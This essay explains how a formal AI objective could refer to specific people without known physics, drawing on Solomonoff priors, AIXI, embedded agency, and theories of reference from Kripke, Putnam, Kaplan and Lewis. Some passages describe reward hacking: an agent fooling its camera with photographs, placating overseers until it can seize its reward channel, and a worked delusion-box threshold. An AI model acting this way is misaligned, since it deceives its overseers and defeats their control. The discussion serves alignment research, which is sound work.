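# How a formal AI objective can refer to our world when its authors do not know fundamental physics

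## What a formal objective has to specify before it is about this world

A formal objective is a goal stated completely in mathematics or code, with no appeal to what its authors meant. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, work on such objectives to know exactly what problem a very capable system would be solving. Much of the difficulty lies in values, since nobody has a formula for a good outcome. But the symbols in the objective must also refer to our universe and to particular people in it, and nobody can write down the laws of our universe or specify where in it we are.

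Suppose the authors want an AI to make the lives of five people go well, one of them a woman named Ana. They might write:

U(h) = Σₚ Σₜ g(p, t, h)

Here h is a history of the world, p runs over the five people, t runs over the moments of their lives, and g scores how well p's life is going at time t. For each action a, the AI computes the expected score, Σₕ Pr(h | a) · U(h), and takes the action with the highest expected score.

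Even with a perfect g, the formula does not yet refer to our world. A history has to be a mathematical object, a list of states of something, and the authors have not said what that something is, which histories are possible, or how probable each one is. "Ana" is a string of three letters, 24 bits in a common encoding, and no rule of mathematics connects it to a woman. Ordinary software can use such strings because the people who use it know which customer a database row stands for, but a formal objective cannot rely on its readers to know what a string refers to. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes the same objection to the standard recipe of writing down a utility function and maximising its expected value, because the recipe does not specify which possible realities the calculation covers, how to distribute probability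 over them, or how to score any one of them.

### Which world, where in it, and which thing there

Three questions hide in the formula, and it helps to keep them apart.

A formal objective has to specify three things. The first is which world it is about. Mathematics can describe infinitely many universes, and the objective has to pick out ours, or at least assign a weight to each candidate. The second is where in that world to look. A complete description of the cosmos would not mark our location, and a large enough cosmos may contain many planets with people on them, so the objective also needs something like an address. The third is what at that location counts as a particular person, such as Ana. Even a description of the right few cubic metres at the right moment would list only the values of fields, or whatever the basic states turn out to be, so the objective has to specify which pattern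 in those values is a person.

An objective can get one of three things right and the others wrong: the laws of physics, the location in the universe, and the rule for identifying the person the AI should look after. If the laws are correct but the location is wrong, the AI would look after a stranger in another galaxy. Even in the correct room, it might look after a photograph of the person if the rule for identifying them is bad.

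### Why the authors can neither paste in physics nor do without it

Copying the known laws of physics into the definition of h is an imperfect repair because those laws are incomplete. The best-tested theory of matter, the Standard Model, covers three of the four fundamental forces and omits gravity, and CERN's *The Standard Model* lists the nature of dark matter among the questions it does not answer. String theory is still the most popular candidate for a unified theory 58 years after it first appeared, but Wolchover (2026) explains in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* that the structure it proposes is probably too small ever to detect.

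AI may speed up the search for the final laws of physics. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. He adds that the most open questions in physics are so open that nobody can tell how quickly AI will help with them. However long the search takes, an AI that carries it out needs an objective before the final laws are known.

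Writing today's theory into the objective could exclude our world. If every history the objective allows obeys the Standard Model and nothing else, none of those histories contains gravity. Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that reality looked Newtonian to the scientists of past centuries. He argues that a definition of intelligent learning should not presuppose that present-day science is right, because the system may come to know more than its programmers.

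Authors can avoid physics altogether by defining the objective on the AI's own inputs, such as a camera feed or a reward signal, which consist of numbers. They need no theory of matter to write "maximise the sum of the rewards received", and the machine's wiring determines which camera and reward channel they mean. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has an objective of this kind.

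An objective defined over an AI's inputs gives the AI a reason to control those inputs, but no other reason to care what they indicate about the world. In Soares's example, an agent earns reward only when smiling human faces appear on its video feed. A sufficiently capable agent puts a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keeps it there. Human overseers could punish the agent when they catch it doing this, but if it understands that they control the reward, it has an incentive to placate them until it can take control of the reward channel.

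Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave the worry a more mathematical form, described in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" that can rewrite the agent's observations before they reach it. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r, which is below 1, be the average reward it can earn without the box. With the box, the agent gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so a plan to use it is worth at least p. A plan not to use it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent therefore prefers the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If it can earn 0.9 on average without the box, it needs to be about 91% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer than that by exploring. A software demonstration, *AIXIjs* (2017), puts an agent in a small grid world where one tile lets it replace every reward with the largest number the programming language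 can safely hold, roughly 10¹⁶.

Hibbard notes that the delusion-box arguments are not complete proofs, and that Ring and Orseau exempted one kind of agent, which seeks only knowledge and does not consistently choose the box. So the objection applies only to objectives that reward particular inputs as a stand-in for something outside the machine. Authors who care about Ana would be writing an objective of this kind.

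Allowing more general functions does not help much either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function, but the function is still defined on the history of actions and inputs. Such a function can bear on the outside world only if computing it includes inferring from the history what that world is like. Hibbard proposes this approach, in which the agent infers a model of its environment and computes utility from the model's states. He compares it to his concern for his dogs, who are out of sight in the kitchen. He judges how they are from his mental picture of the house, and covering his eyes would not make them happier.

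For the physical world, however, the authors know only part of the model in advance. Hibbard has them supply specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which the agent matches to structures in the model it has learned. He concedes that the specifications may match nothing. They might also match the wrong thing, in which case the three questions must be answered again for a model that nobody has seen yet.

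### Programs as hypotheses about universes

If the authors cannot name the right physics, they can try to include it in a list of hypotheses. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a list of everything that a computer can compute, so that each hypothesis is a program. For physics the relevant kind is a world-program, which computes the whole history of a possible universe. One program might compute Newtonian billiard balls, another the Standard Model to some chosen precision, and another a theory that no physicist has thought of. The authors need not know which program is right, but they must assume that at least one is right or close enough. Soares observes that the Standard Model seems computable to any finite precision, but he leaves open whether the set of all programs contains our universe.

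The list needs an ordering, and the usual one is by length. The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length near a million bits, because a program that produces it can hardly be shorter than the record itself.

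The universal prior turns length into probability. A program of length L gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, so every extra bit halves it. One way to picture this is to toss a fair coin for each bit of a computer's program: the chance of producing one particular program of L bits is exactly 2⁻ᴸ. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of a longer one, or the weights would add up to more than 1. The prior weight of some data x is then the sum over all the programs whose output begins with x:

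M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, one compares M(x followed by 0) with M(x followed by 1).

Suppose only three programs fit the data so far, and A has 10 bits, B has 12 and C has 20. Their weights are 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and 1/1,048,576, a ratio of 1,024 : 256 : 1. Dividing by the total, 1,281, gives A 79.9% of the probability, B 20.0% and C 0.08%. If A outputs 1 next and the other two output 0, the predicted probability of a 1 is 79.9%. If a 0 arrives instead, A is eliminated and B's share rises to 99.6%, because B and C are still in the ratio 256 : 1. If B then gets the next output wrong, C has all the probability, even though it started with about a thousandth of A's. The number of programs matters as well as their length, so four 12-bit programs that agree with each other together weigh as much as one 10-bit program.

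In this example, each program outputs only the data. A world-program outputs a whole universe with the data somewhere inside it, so a hypothesis that predicts the data also needs additional bits to specify how to find them there.

The weights depend on which universal machine the authors choose for measuring length. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, and a program's length depends on the machine much as a text's length depends on its language. On another machine program A might take 14 bits and program B 9, and B would then start with 32 times A's weight. If a translator from one machine to the other takes c bits to write, no program's description length grows by more than c bits. With c = 100 the weights could differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, but a hundred observations that one hypothesis predicts with certainty and its rival gives even odds would cancel that.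 Defenders of the prior therefore say that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate.

The choice of universal machine matters little for predictions once the AI has enough data. But if two world-programs agree on everything the AI will ever observe, the ratio of their probabilities stays where the machine set it at the start. One of them might contain Ana and the other only a device that feeds the camera pictures of her. An objective that is supposed to be about Ana has to distinguish the two, even though a pure predictor doesn't need to.

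The universal prior is also uncomputable. Finding M(x) exactly would require knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print x, and a program that has not yet printed x might still do so later. Alan Turing's result on the halting problem rules out a general test. A computer can instead run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a total when it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but in general one cannot tell how far it still has to go. Such approximations are also less reassuring than the exact theory, because computable versions that start from different machines need not converge on each other.

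Theorists use the prior anyway, as an ideal. According to Soares, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its predictions converge to the true probabilities for any computable source of bits, so it shows what good learning would look like with no limit on computation. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to chess, where Claude Shannon in 1950 described ideal play as a search through the full tree of moves. No machine could carry out that search, but chess programmers needed the idea before they could say what their shortcuts were approximating. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly treats AIXI, which uses the same prior, as an uncomputable upper bound whose known approximations, though still impractical, suggest steady improvement with more computing power and data. A formal objective can also contain an uncomputable quantity in its definition. The AI would then have to estimate that quantity, as a mathematician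 estimates a number that no one can calculate exactly, and the authors would be relying on the estimate being good.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Solomonoff's set-up also assumes, importantly for reference, that the predictor is outside what it predicts and receives bits through an input channel. AIXI adds an output channel for actions. For each plan, it sums the weights of the programs that would produce given inputs in response to the plan's actions, and uses these sums to calculate the expected reward. It then takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward. Alignment theorists call such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Its hypotheses predict its inputs directly, and it does not model itself as part of the world.

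*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about his own brain, since it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no clear line between input and output, is smaller than the world she has to model, can reason about herself and change herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else. Any AI that people build will be in Emmy's position.

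Soares describes a box that gives an agent one prize for an ordinary request, or ten if the agent cracks the lock, which takes a very heavy computation. If a thermometer detects that the agent is running too hot, all the prizes are destroyed. Whether the agent should crack the lock depends on how much heat its own computation produces, and a hypothesis that only maps actions to inputs cannot represent that heat. Soares also considers a predictor that limits its computation by ignoring every program that needs more than a fixed number of steps per turn. Running the remaining programs takes the predictor itself more steps than that limit, as does running any world that contains it, so the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

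Simply adding the agent's actions to the data doesn't fix this. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version of AIXI that applies the universal prior to one joint string of actions and inputs. They proved that, even when the environment only repeats the agent's last action back to it, the probability this version gives to the true inputs falls towards zero for some action sequences. A real agent might never produce these worst-case sequences, and rescaling the prior into a proper probability distribution restores learning when the environment is deterministic.

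*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gets further. In its theory, a hypothesis is a universe that includes the agent, so the agent has to predict its own actions as well as its inputs. The paper constructs a prior that covers all computable universes and still includes the true one. But the agent still predicts actions and inputs, and Ana is neither. To refer to her, an embedded agent has to treat its camera as another object in the world, with a bridge rule that specifies which physical events are its inputs, and then work from the camera to the woman in front of it.

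## How people refer to water and to the actual world without knowing physics

People referred to things in the world long before they knew much physics, so ignorance of physics does not by itself prevent reference. An English speaker who asked for water in 1750 was asking for H₂O, although no chemist yet knew that water contains hydrogen and oxygen. Several philosophers explained in the 1970s how this is possible, but their explanations rely mostly on things that a speaker has and a formula lacks.

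### Names, samples and the chain back to the thing

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held that a name stands in for a description. This older theory would have suited people writing a formal objective, because a description can be written down. On this theory, "Gödel" refers to whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt really proved the theorem and Gödel took the credit. The description theory then implies that people whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved the theorem have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke says they have been talking about Gödel and were wrong about him.

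Many speakers know too little to give a description that picks out the person they are naming. Someone who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist can still refer to Feynman, even though that description also fits Murray Gell-Mann. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, considers this argument from ignorance and error Kripke's most powerful argument against description theories.

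In Kripke's account, reference starts with a "baptism". Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same person as before. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. The actual chain determines whom the name refers to, even if the speaker is wrong about it. A man who learned "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator still refers to the orator, even if he now thinks he got the name from Jones, who uses it for a German spy.

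Kripke says a baptism can use a description to fix a name's reference without giving the name's meaning. For example, someone might stipulate that one metre is the length of a certain bar in Paris at a moment t₀. The bar need not have had that length, because it could have been hotter at t₀ and so longer than a metre. "One metre" is a rigid designator, Kripke's term for an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation, whereas "the length of the bar at t₀" refers to whatever length the bar has at t₀ in the situation under discussion.

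This difference matters in practice for a machine that pursues goals. If it has to build a wall ten times as long as the bar, it can make the task easier by sawing the bar in half. Sawing the bar does not help if the task is to build a wall ten metres long and t₀ has already passed. The delusion box works on agents whose objective resembles the first task, because their reward is whatever number arrives through the channel.

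Words for substances work in a similar way. Kripke imagines a baptism of gold in which the speaker points to some items and stipulates that gold is the substance almost all of them are made of. The "almost" allows for a few pieces of fool's gold. Nobody present has to know that gold has atomic number 79. Chemists can discover that later, and can also discover that some of the properties by which people recognised gold were illusions.

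Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that its lakes and rain consist of a liquid with a long chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750, Oscar₁ on Earth and his counterpart Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have the same thoughts, feelings and inner monologue. Yet Oscar₁'s "water" refers to H₂O and Oscar₂'s refers to XYZ, even though their scientific communities would have needed about fifty more years to discover the difference.

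Human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars could not be exact physical copies. Putnam gives other examples without this flaw. He admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and has exactly the same concept of both. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because other people in his community can tell the trees apart.

According to Putnam's account of the word "water", something is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in this glass. To use this rule, a speaker needs a sample and the relation "same liquid as", but does not need to know what makes two samples the same liquid chemically. Further research can establish that and correct earlier mistakes about it.

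Defining water as the same liquid as the stuff in a particular glass fails if the glass contains gin. Putnam therefore adds the presupposition that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what speakers have called water, and a series of fallback conditions in case it isn't. Kripke considers what people would do if their sample of gold turned out to be badly mixed. They might say that there are two kinds of gold, or drop the word. Speakers can make such decisions when the need arises, but people writing a formal objective would have to write the fallback conditions in advance, for surprises in a physics they don't know.

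They would also need a more exact account than Kripke gives. He says he is offering a better picture of reference, not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. A causal chain is not always enough to fix what a name refers to. "Santa Claus" may have a causal link to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him. Kripke's account also assumes that speakers intend to keep the same reference, so it uses the notion of reference to explain reference.

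In a footnote, Kripke credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with the point that a description theory would be trivially true if anyone stated the conditions for reference without using the notion of reference. "The thing that meets those conditions" would itself be a description. Kripke doubts that such a statement exists. Anyone writing a formal objective needs one, although it only has to work for the few things the objective is about.

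### "I", "now" and "actual"

There are some words for which philosophers do have an exact rule. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, studies indexicals, the expressions whose reference depends on who uses them and where. He separates two kinds of meaning. The character of an expression is a function from contexts to contents, and the content is in turn a function from possible circumstances to things or truth values. For "I" the rule is:

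referent of "I" in context c = the speaker or writer in c

Suppose Ana says "I am in Lisbon now" on 3 May. The character of her sentence is the meaning that every competent English speaker knows. Applied to her context, it gives the content that Ana is in Lisbon on 3 May. To find out whether that is true, one has to check where Ana was when she spoke.

The rule works even for speakers who know almost nothing about their situation. Kaplan's example is a kidnapped heiress in the boot of a car, who knows neither the time nor where she is. When she thinks "It is quiet here now", her "here" and "now" still refer to the right place and moment, because the context alone determines what they refer to.

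Someone still has to decide which context counts. Kaplan mentions the answering machine message "I am not here now", where "now" refers to when a caller hears it, not when it was recorded. An AI's authors would face the same choice if they wrote "now" into a program on Monday and it ran on Friday, on a different computer.

David Lewis (1970), in *Anselm and Actuality*, extends this treatment to whole worlds. He proposes that "actual" is an indexical, which refers at any world w to w, much as "present" refers at any time t to t. Our world alone is actual, he says, but that does not make it radically different from other worlds, whose inhabitants are equally right to call their own worlds actual if they use the word as we do. He rejects as indefensible the common picture of the actual world as solid and vivid among countless ghostly alternatives.

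Lewis believed that other possible worlds exist just as ours does. Bricker (2014), in *Absolute Actuality Plurality of Worlds*, notes that few philosophers have been able to believe this. He contrasts it with a realism on which actuality is an absolute property that some worlds have and others lack. Even if there is such a property, it would not help someone pick our universe out of a list of world-programs. A program computes the same history whether or not that history is real, so neither its code nor its output could show that the history is actual.

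Kripke objected that philosophers discussed possible worlds as if they were looking at each one through a telescope and had to identify Richard Nixon there by his qualities. Nixon is in our world, so we can refer to him directly and ask what might have happened to him. An AI that starts from a list of world-programs does have to identify people by their qualities, because it has only the histories that the programs compute and no Ana to start from.

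A complete description of the right world would still not tell someone in it which inhabitant they are, as Lewis shows in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). He imagines a world with two gods who know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and no further fact about the world could tell him, since he already knows them all. Each god lacks one bit of information, which is whether he is the one on the tallest mountain or the one on the coldest.

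Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, illustrates the advantage of this view with an example. A man sees someone with a stained collar and thinks "His collar is stained", without realising that he is looking in a mirror. He believes something about the right man, but he will not change his shirt until he thinks "*My* collar is stained".

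The utility function U(h) from the example of Ana and her four companions takes only a history h. Both gods live in the same history, so any such function gives them the same score, and neither could use it to express the wish "let *me* be warm". A goal of that kind needs a function U(h, x), where x is an individual or a place and time within h. Philosophers call the pair (h, x) a centred world. An objective about Ana can omit x only if some description of her fits exactly one person in h, which is hard to guarantee because the universe may be large enough to contain a duplicate of her.

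### Why structure alone does not pick out anything

Since a formula has no speaker, its authors might try to describe the structure of what they care about, meaning how its parts relate to each other, and let the AI look for a match. In the 1920s, Russell thought physics could give us only this kind of knowledge about the world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that purely structural knowledge amounts to almost nothing.

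A world might contain three things: a cup of tea at 60 °C, Ana at 37 °C and a windowpane at 5 °C. A purely structural theory of it might include the claim that some relation R arranges the three in a line. In logic any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so there are 2⁹, or 512, relations on three things. Six of them arrange the things in a line. "Hotter than" gives the order tea, Ana, pane, and "heavier than" gives Ana, pane, tea. "Colder than" and "lighter than" reverse these two. The last two relations may not correspond to anything of interest, but one can define them by listing their pairs. The claim that some R exists is therefore true of any three things, and we learn from it only how many things there are. Newman reached this conclusion about knowledge of pure structure in general.

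Specifying one of the six relations takes about 2.6 bits, and with a thousand things in a line it takes about 8,500. Those bits would be useless without labels for the things, and the authors have no such labels.

In a letter to Newman dated 24 April 1928, Russell largely conceded the point. He explained that he had not really meant that we know nothing but structure, because he had always assumed that our perceptions are continuous in space and time with the rest of the world. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a "not" is missing from the text of this letter and that restoring it changes our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge.

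In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) used a related argument against the idea that our words have one correct interpretation. He starts from a theory that passes every test we could give it. If the theory is consistent, it is true under some interpretation, by results from model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations of formal languages. We can then match the objects of that interpretation with the objects in the world, so that the theory comes out true of the world as well, whatever its words were supposed to mean.

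The three-thing world is enough to show how interpretations can multiply. Suppose Ana weighs 60 kg, the pane 10 kg and the tea, with its china cup, 0.3 kg. Here are two ways to read the same vocabulary:

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the tea" | the tea | Ana |
| "Ana" | Ana | the pane |
| "the pane" | the pane | the tea |
| "is hotter than" | is hotter than | is heavier than |
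| "is a person" | is a person | is a sheet of glass |

"The tea is hotter than Ana" is true on the ordinary reading. On the rival reading it means that Ana is heavier than the pane, which is also true. "The pane is hotter than the tea" is false on both. Every sentence in this vocabulary has the same truth value under the two readings, so more true sentences of the same kind can't exclude the rival. An AI that used the rival reading could agree with its authors about all of these sentences and still aim to protect the pane of glass instead of Ana.

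The obvious reply is that "Ana" refers to Ana because she is causally connected in the right way to people's use of her name. Putnam answers that this is "just adding more theory", because someone can also interpret the words "refer" and "causes" differently in the sentence "names refer to what causes their use".

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks this answer misunderstands what a constraint on reference is. If causation fixes reference, the correct interpretation has to fit the actual causal relations, not just make a sentence about causation true. His preferred constraint is naturalness. Some classes of things are more natural than others, and other things being equal, words refer to the more natural ones. The most natural classes are those that physics discovers. Cats and puddles are less natural, because it takes a long chain of definitions to get to them from particles, and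 a gerrymandered class takes a far longer one. The best interpretation makes most of what we say true while keeping the referents natural, though it may have to trade a little of one for the other.

In the three-thing world, naturalness is not yet enough to rule out the rival reading, because weight is as natural a quantity as temperature. But if the tea cools to 22 °C in an hour, "The tea is hotter than Ana" becomes false on the ordinary reading, while its counterpart, "Ana is heavier than the pane", stays true. The rival reading then fits the facts only if "hotter than" means "heavier than" for the first hour and something else afterwards. As facts accumulate, the rivals that fit all of them become more contrived, and naturalness can then rule them out. A preference for simple interpretations is therefore much more useful to an AI with a long and varied record of the world than to one with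 a record of a single moment.

Lewis's reply relies on the metaphysical assumption that the world itself divides classes into natural and arbitrary ones, as van Fraassen (1997) points out in *Putnam's Paradox*. People who write formal objectives can use the universal prior as a rough formal counterpart to this division, with short programs as the natural classes, although which programs count as short depends on the machine they choose. Putnam later moved back towards realism. In *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism*, he maintains that his argument contained no mistake but rejects some of the assumptions behind it. He says these assumptions had been almost universal in philosophy since Descartes and that his critics had never questioned them either.

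### Brains in vats and people in simulations

If reference depends on causal history, a being with a strange history will refer to strange things. In 1981, Putnam applied this idea to a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat of nutrients while a computer feeds it the experiences of an ordinary life. He drew a conclusion about whether such a brain could think "I am a brain in a vat" and be right.

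Putnam first describes an ant that crawls over a beach and happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never had anything to do with Churchill and has not drawn a picture of him, because resemblance alone does not make a mark refer to anything. Similarly, no vat has ever had the right causal connection to the brain's use of the word "vat". The word is connected only to whatever in the computer produces the brain's experiences of vats. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is about vats of that sort, and it is false because the brain is not in one of them within its simulated life. The thought is also false for someone with an ordinary body, so nobody who thinks it can be right.

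The argument only works for a brain that has been in a vat all its life, since one that surgeons removed last week would still have the history that lets its words refer to real vats. The argument also depends on semantic externalism, the view that what our words mean depends partly on our surroundings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* explains. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, it is much less clear what the argument proves. A brain in a vat could go through the same reasoning word for word, including the conclusion. Ludwig, in *Brains in a Vat*, objects that Putnam's account, together with assumptions he makes in the argument, implies that we cannot know what we mean or think.

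The philosopher David Chalmers agrees that the brain is mostly right about its world, but he does not think the vat hypothesis is confused. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, he considers a counterpart of himself in a vat who believes that he is at a desk in Tucson. Chalmers argues that the hypothesis is about what reality consists of, and that it does not make almost all of the counterpart's beliefs false, as is usually thought. It amounts to three claims: physical processes are computational at bottom, our minds are separate from those processes but interact with them, and beings outside our space and time created the physical world. Someone who learned all this would learn something astonishing about desks, but would still be right that desks exist. The counterpart's word "desk" refers to a real object that consists of computation.

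In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers holds, unlike Putnam, that we cannot rule out that we are in a simulation. His argument that simulated things are real relies on the idea that physics describes roles, so photons are whatever plays the photon role. To escape Newman's objection, such a role must require real causes and effects, not just any relation with the right structure. The view remains disputed. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers (2024) replies to Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who both deny that the objects in a simulation would be real. Peacocke also holds that we can know we are not in one.

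If Chalmers is right, and simulated people are as numerous as one branch of Nick Bostrom's simulation argument implies, then each simulated author who says "Ana" would be referring to the Ana in that author's own simulation. The authors could therefore talk about their friend without finding out whether their world is a simulation. They would have more difficulty specifying which Ana they mean to an AI that is considering all the simulations at once.

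### What a formula would need in place of a speaker

Like the ant's line in the sand, a formula on paper has no intention to refer to Ana, even if its shape fits her perfectly. The mathematics also does not include the history of how her friends came to write it. If that history is to matter, the program that runs the formula has to supply it.

The authors could try to copy the baptism of gold by storing a photograph of Ana on the AI's computer and defining "Ana" as the person who caused this photograph. They don't have to describe Ana or know what she consists of, and they can fix the definition to a past moment so that the AI gains nothing by replacing the picture. But they have to state each part of the definition mathematically. "This photograph" has to pick out certain physical events in a history whose basic states nobody has seen yet. "Caused" has to be defined for every candidate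 physics, and it has to select Ana from among the picture's other causes, such as the lamp, the lens and the photographer.

The word "person" makes that selection, but it is risky. Peter Geach, whom Kripke discusses, held that anyone who names a thing by pointing at it must say what sort of thing it is, because otherwise "Nixon" might name a nose, or one moment in a man's life. Kripke replies that the speaker can be wrong about the sort of thing and still name it, as when Lot takes his guests for men and they turn out to be angels. In such a case, a formula with a strict test for persons would pick out nobody, but one with a loose test might accept the nose.

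Kaplan's rule for "I" is more promising because it is already a function, and the authors could write a similar one. Given a history and the place in it where the program is running, the function would return the people who built the machine, or the person at the keyboard. The program runs on a physical computer with a definite history, whatever the final laws of physics turn out to be.

But the program doesn't receive this context as an argument. It receives only bits, and the same bits could arrive in another laboratory or inside a simulation, where the function would return a different person, just as "I" refers to someone else when another person says it. The authors can let the context complete the reference, as the heiress does in the boot of the car, only if the AI can work out where in each candidate world it is running. That requires an address, which takes additional bits to specify,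 and a theory that describes a larger universe may need a longer address.

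## Theories of everything and the information needed to locate an observer

Physicists who look for a theory of everything usually leave out the observer's location. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that they should include it, because a theory that describes a whole universe predicts nothing for a particular observer until it specifies where in that universe the observer is. He therefore counts the bits needed to specify the location as part of the theory. Hutter, who also defined AIXI, is writing about physics, but anyone who writes a formal AI objective faces the same problem.

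He illustrates the point with a theory that consists of a very short program, which prints the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on in a single endless line. The line contains every finite string of bits. If a finite string could record the whole history of our universe, the line contains that recording, along with a recording of every other finite universe. But the recording is itself a binary number, so giving its address in the line takes about as many bits as writing it out. Someone could shorten the address by computing the recording from the laws of physics, but the address would then contain the theory that the line was supposed to replace.

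A more serious candidate, which Hutter calls the universal theory, is a program that runs all other programs in turns, a little at a time, and interleaves their outputs into one string. If our universe is computable, the output contains its whole history. But to predict anything with the universal theory, we have to specify which program is ours by writing out our world-program. The total length is that of the world-program plus a constant, so the universal theory is always nearly as good as the best theory physicists could find, but it doesn't help them find it.

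### Paying for the laws and for the address

In Hutter's formal version, a world-program q prints the universe as one long string. A second program s reads that string and prints what one observer observes, for example everything that a certain video camera records. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, he selects the one with the smallest total:

length(q) + length(s)

Program s is the address, together with whatever it takes to turn the physical states at that address into camera data. A theory can save bits on its laws and lose them again on its address, as some of Hutter's candidates do:

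| Theory | Laws | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Earth at the centre | long, with many fitted parameters | very short |
| Sun at the centre | shorter | a little longer, because Earth is one of eight moving planets |
| Standard Model plus gravity | perhaps 160,000 bits in a naive program | about a hundred bits more |
| String theory | elegant, but about as long once it specifies how the extra dimensions curl up | about the same |
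| All programs at once | short | a whole theory of our universe, plus our place in it |
| All binary numbers in a line | shortest | a record of the entire universe |

The figure of about a hundred bits comes from a rough count. Hutter puts the number of stars at 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ and multiplies by three to include those that have burned out. If we sort them by date of birth, specifying the Sun's position in the list takes about 75 bits. Picking Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person out of 7 billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, or 14 bytes, which is little to add to theories that predict so much better than those with humans at the centre.

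However, the census leaves out some of the information needed. A program can sort stars by age only if it can identify a star in the raw states of the physics, and the last step requires it to identify a human being. Hutter mentions coordinates as an alternative. Within the visible universe, specifying a position to the nearest metre and a time to the nearest second takes about 330 bits, and doesn't require defining "star" or "human". But s still has to find the observer's data within that cubic metre of space.

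Recording random events can take far more bits than specifying the observer's location. If a theory assigns the observations probability P, Hutter adds −log₂ P bits to record what happened. A thousand quantum measurements, each with two equally likely results, therefore add a thousand bits. A many-worlds theory, in which every result happens in some branch, has no random results to record, but specifying the observer's branch takes the same thousand bits.

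Hutter also argues for preferring short programs without assuming that simpler ones are better. If a 10-bit program fits our observations, anyone can add 90 arbitrary bits that the machine never reads, so about 2⁹⁰ of the programs with exactly 100 bits do the same thing. A 12-bit program has only about 2⁸⁸ such versions. If our universe comes from a long program drawn at random, the 10-bit laws are four times as likely as the 12-bit ones. The argument assumes that our universe, and our place in it, are random draws from everything computable. Nobody can test that assumption, but Hutter considers it reasonable for someone who has not observed anything yet.

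### Adding up all the addresses

UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") keeps all the pairs of programs and adds up their weights, whereas Hutter's rule keeps only the shortest pair. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the idea on a mailing list and later gave it up for a different approach to decisions, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) uses the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) to describe what exists, and self-selection to describe how we relate to it.

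The things that receive weight are observer-moments, stretches of experience too short to contain a noticeable change. If world-program w together with address a produces observer-moment x, the pair contributes to x's weight:

weight(x) = Σ 2^(−length of w − length of a), over pairs (w, a) that produce x

You should then expect to be in a particular observer-moment in proportion to its weight.

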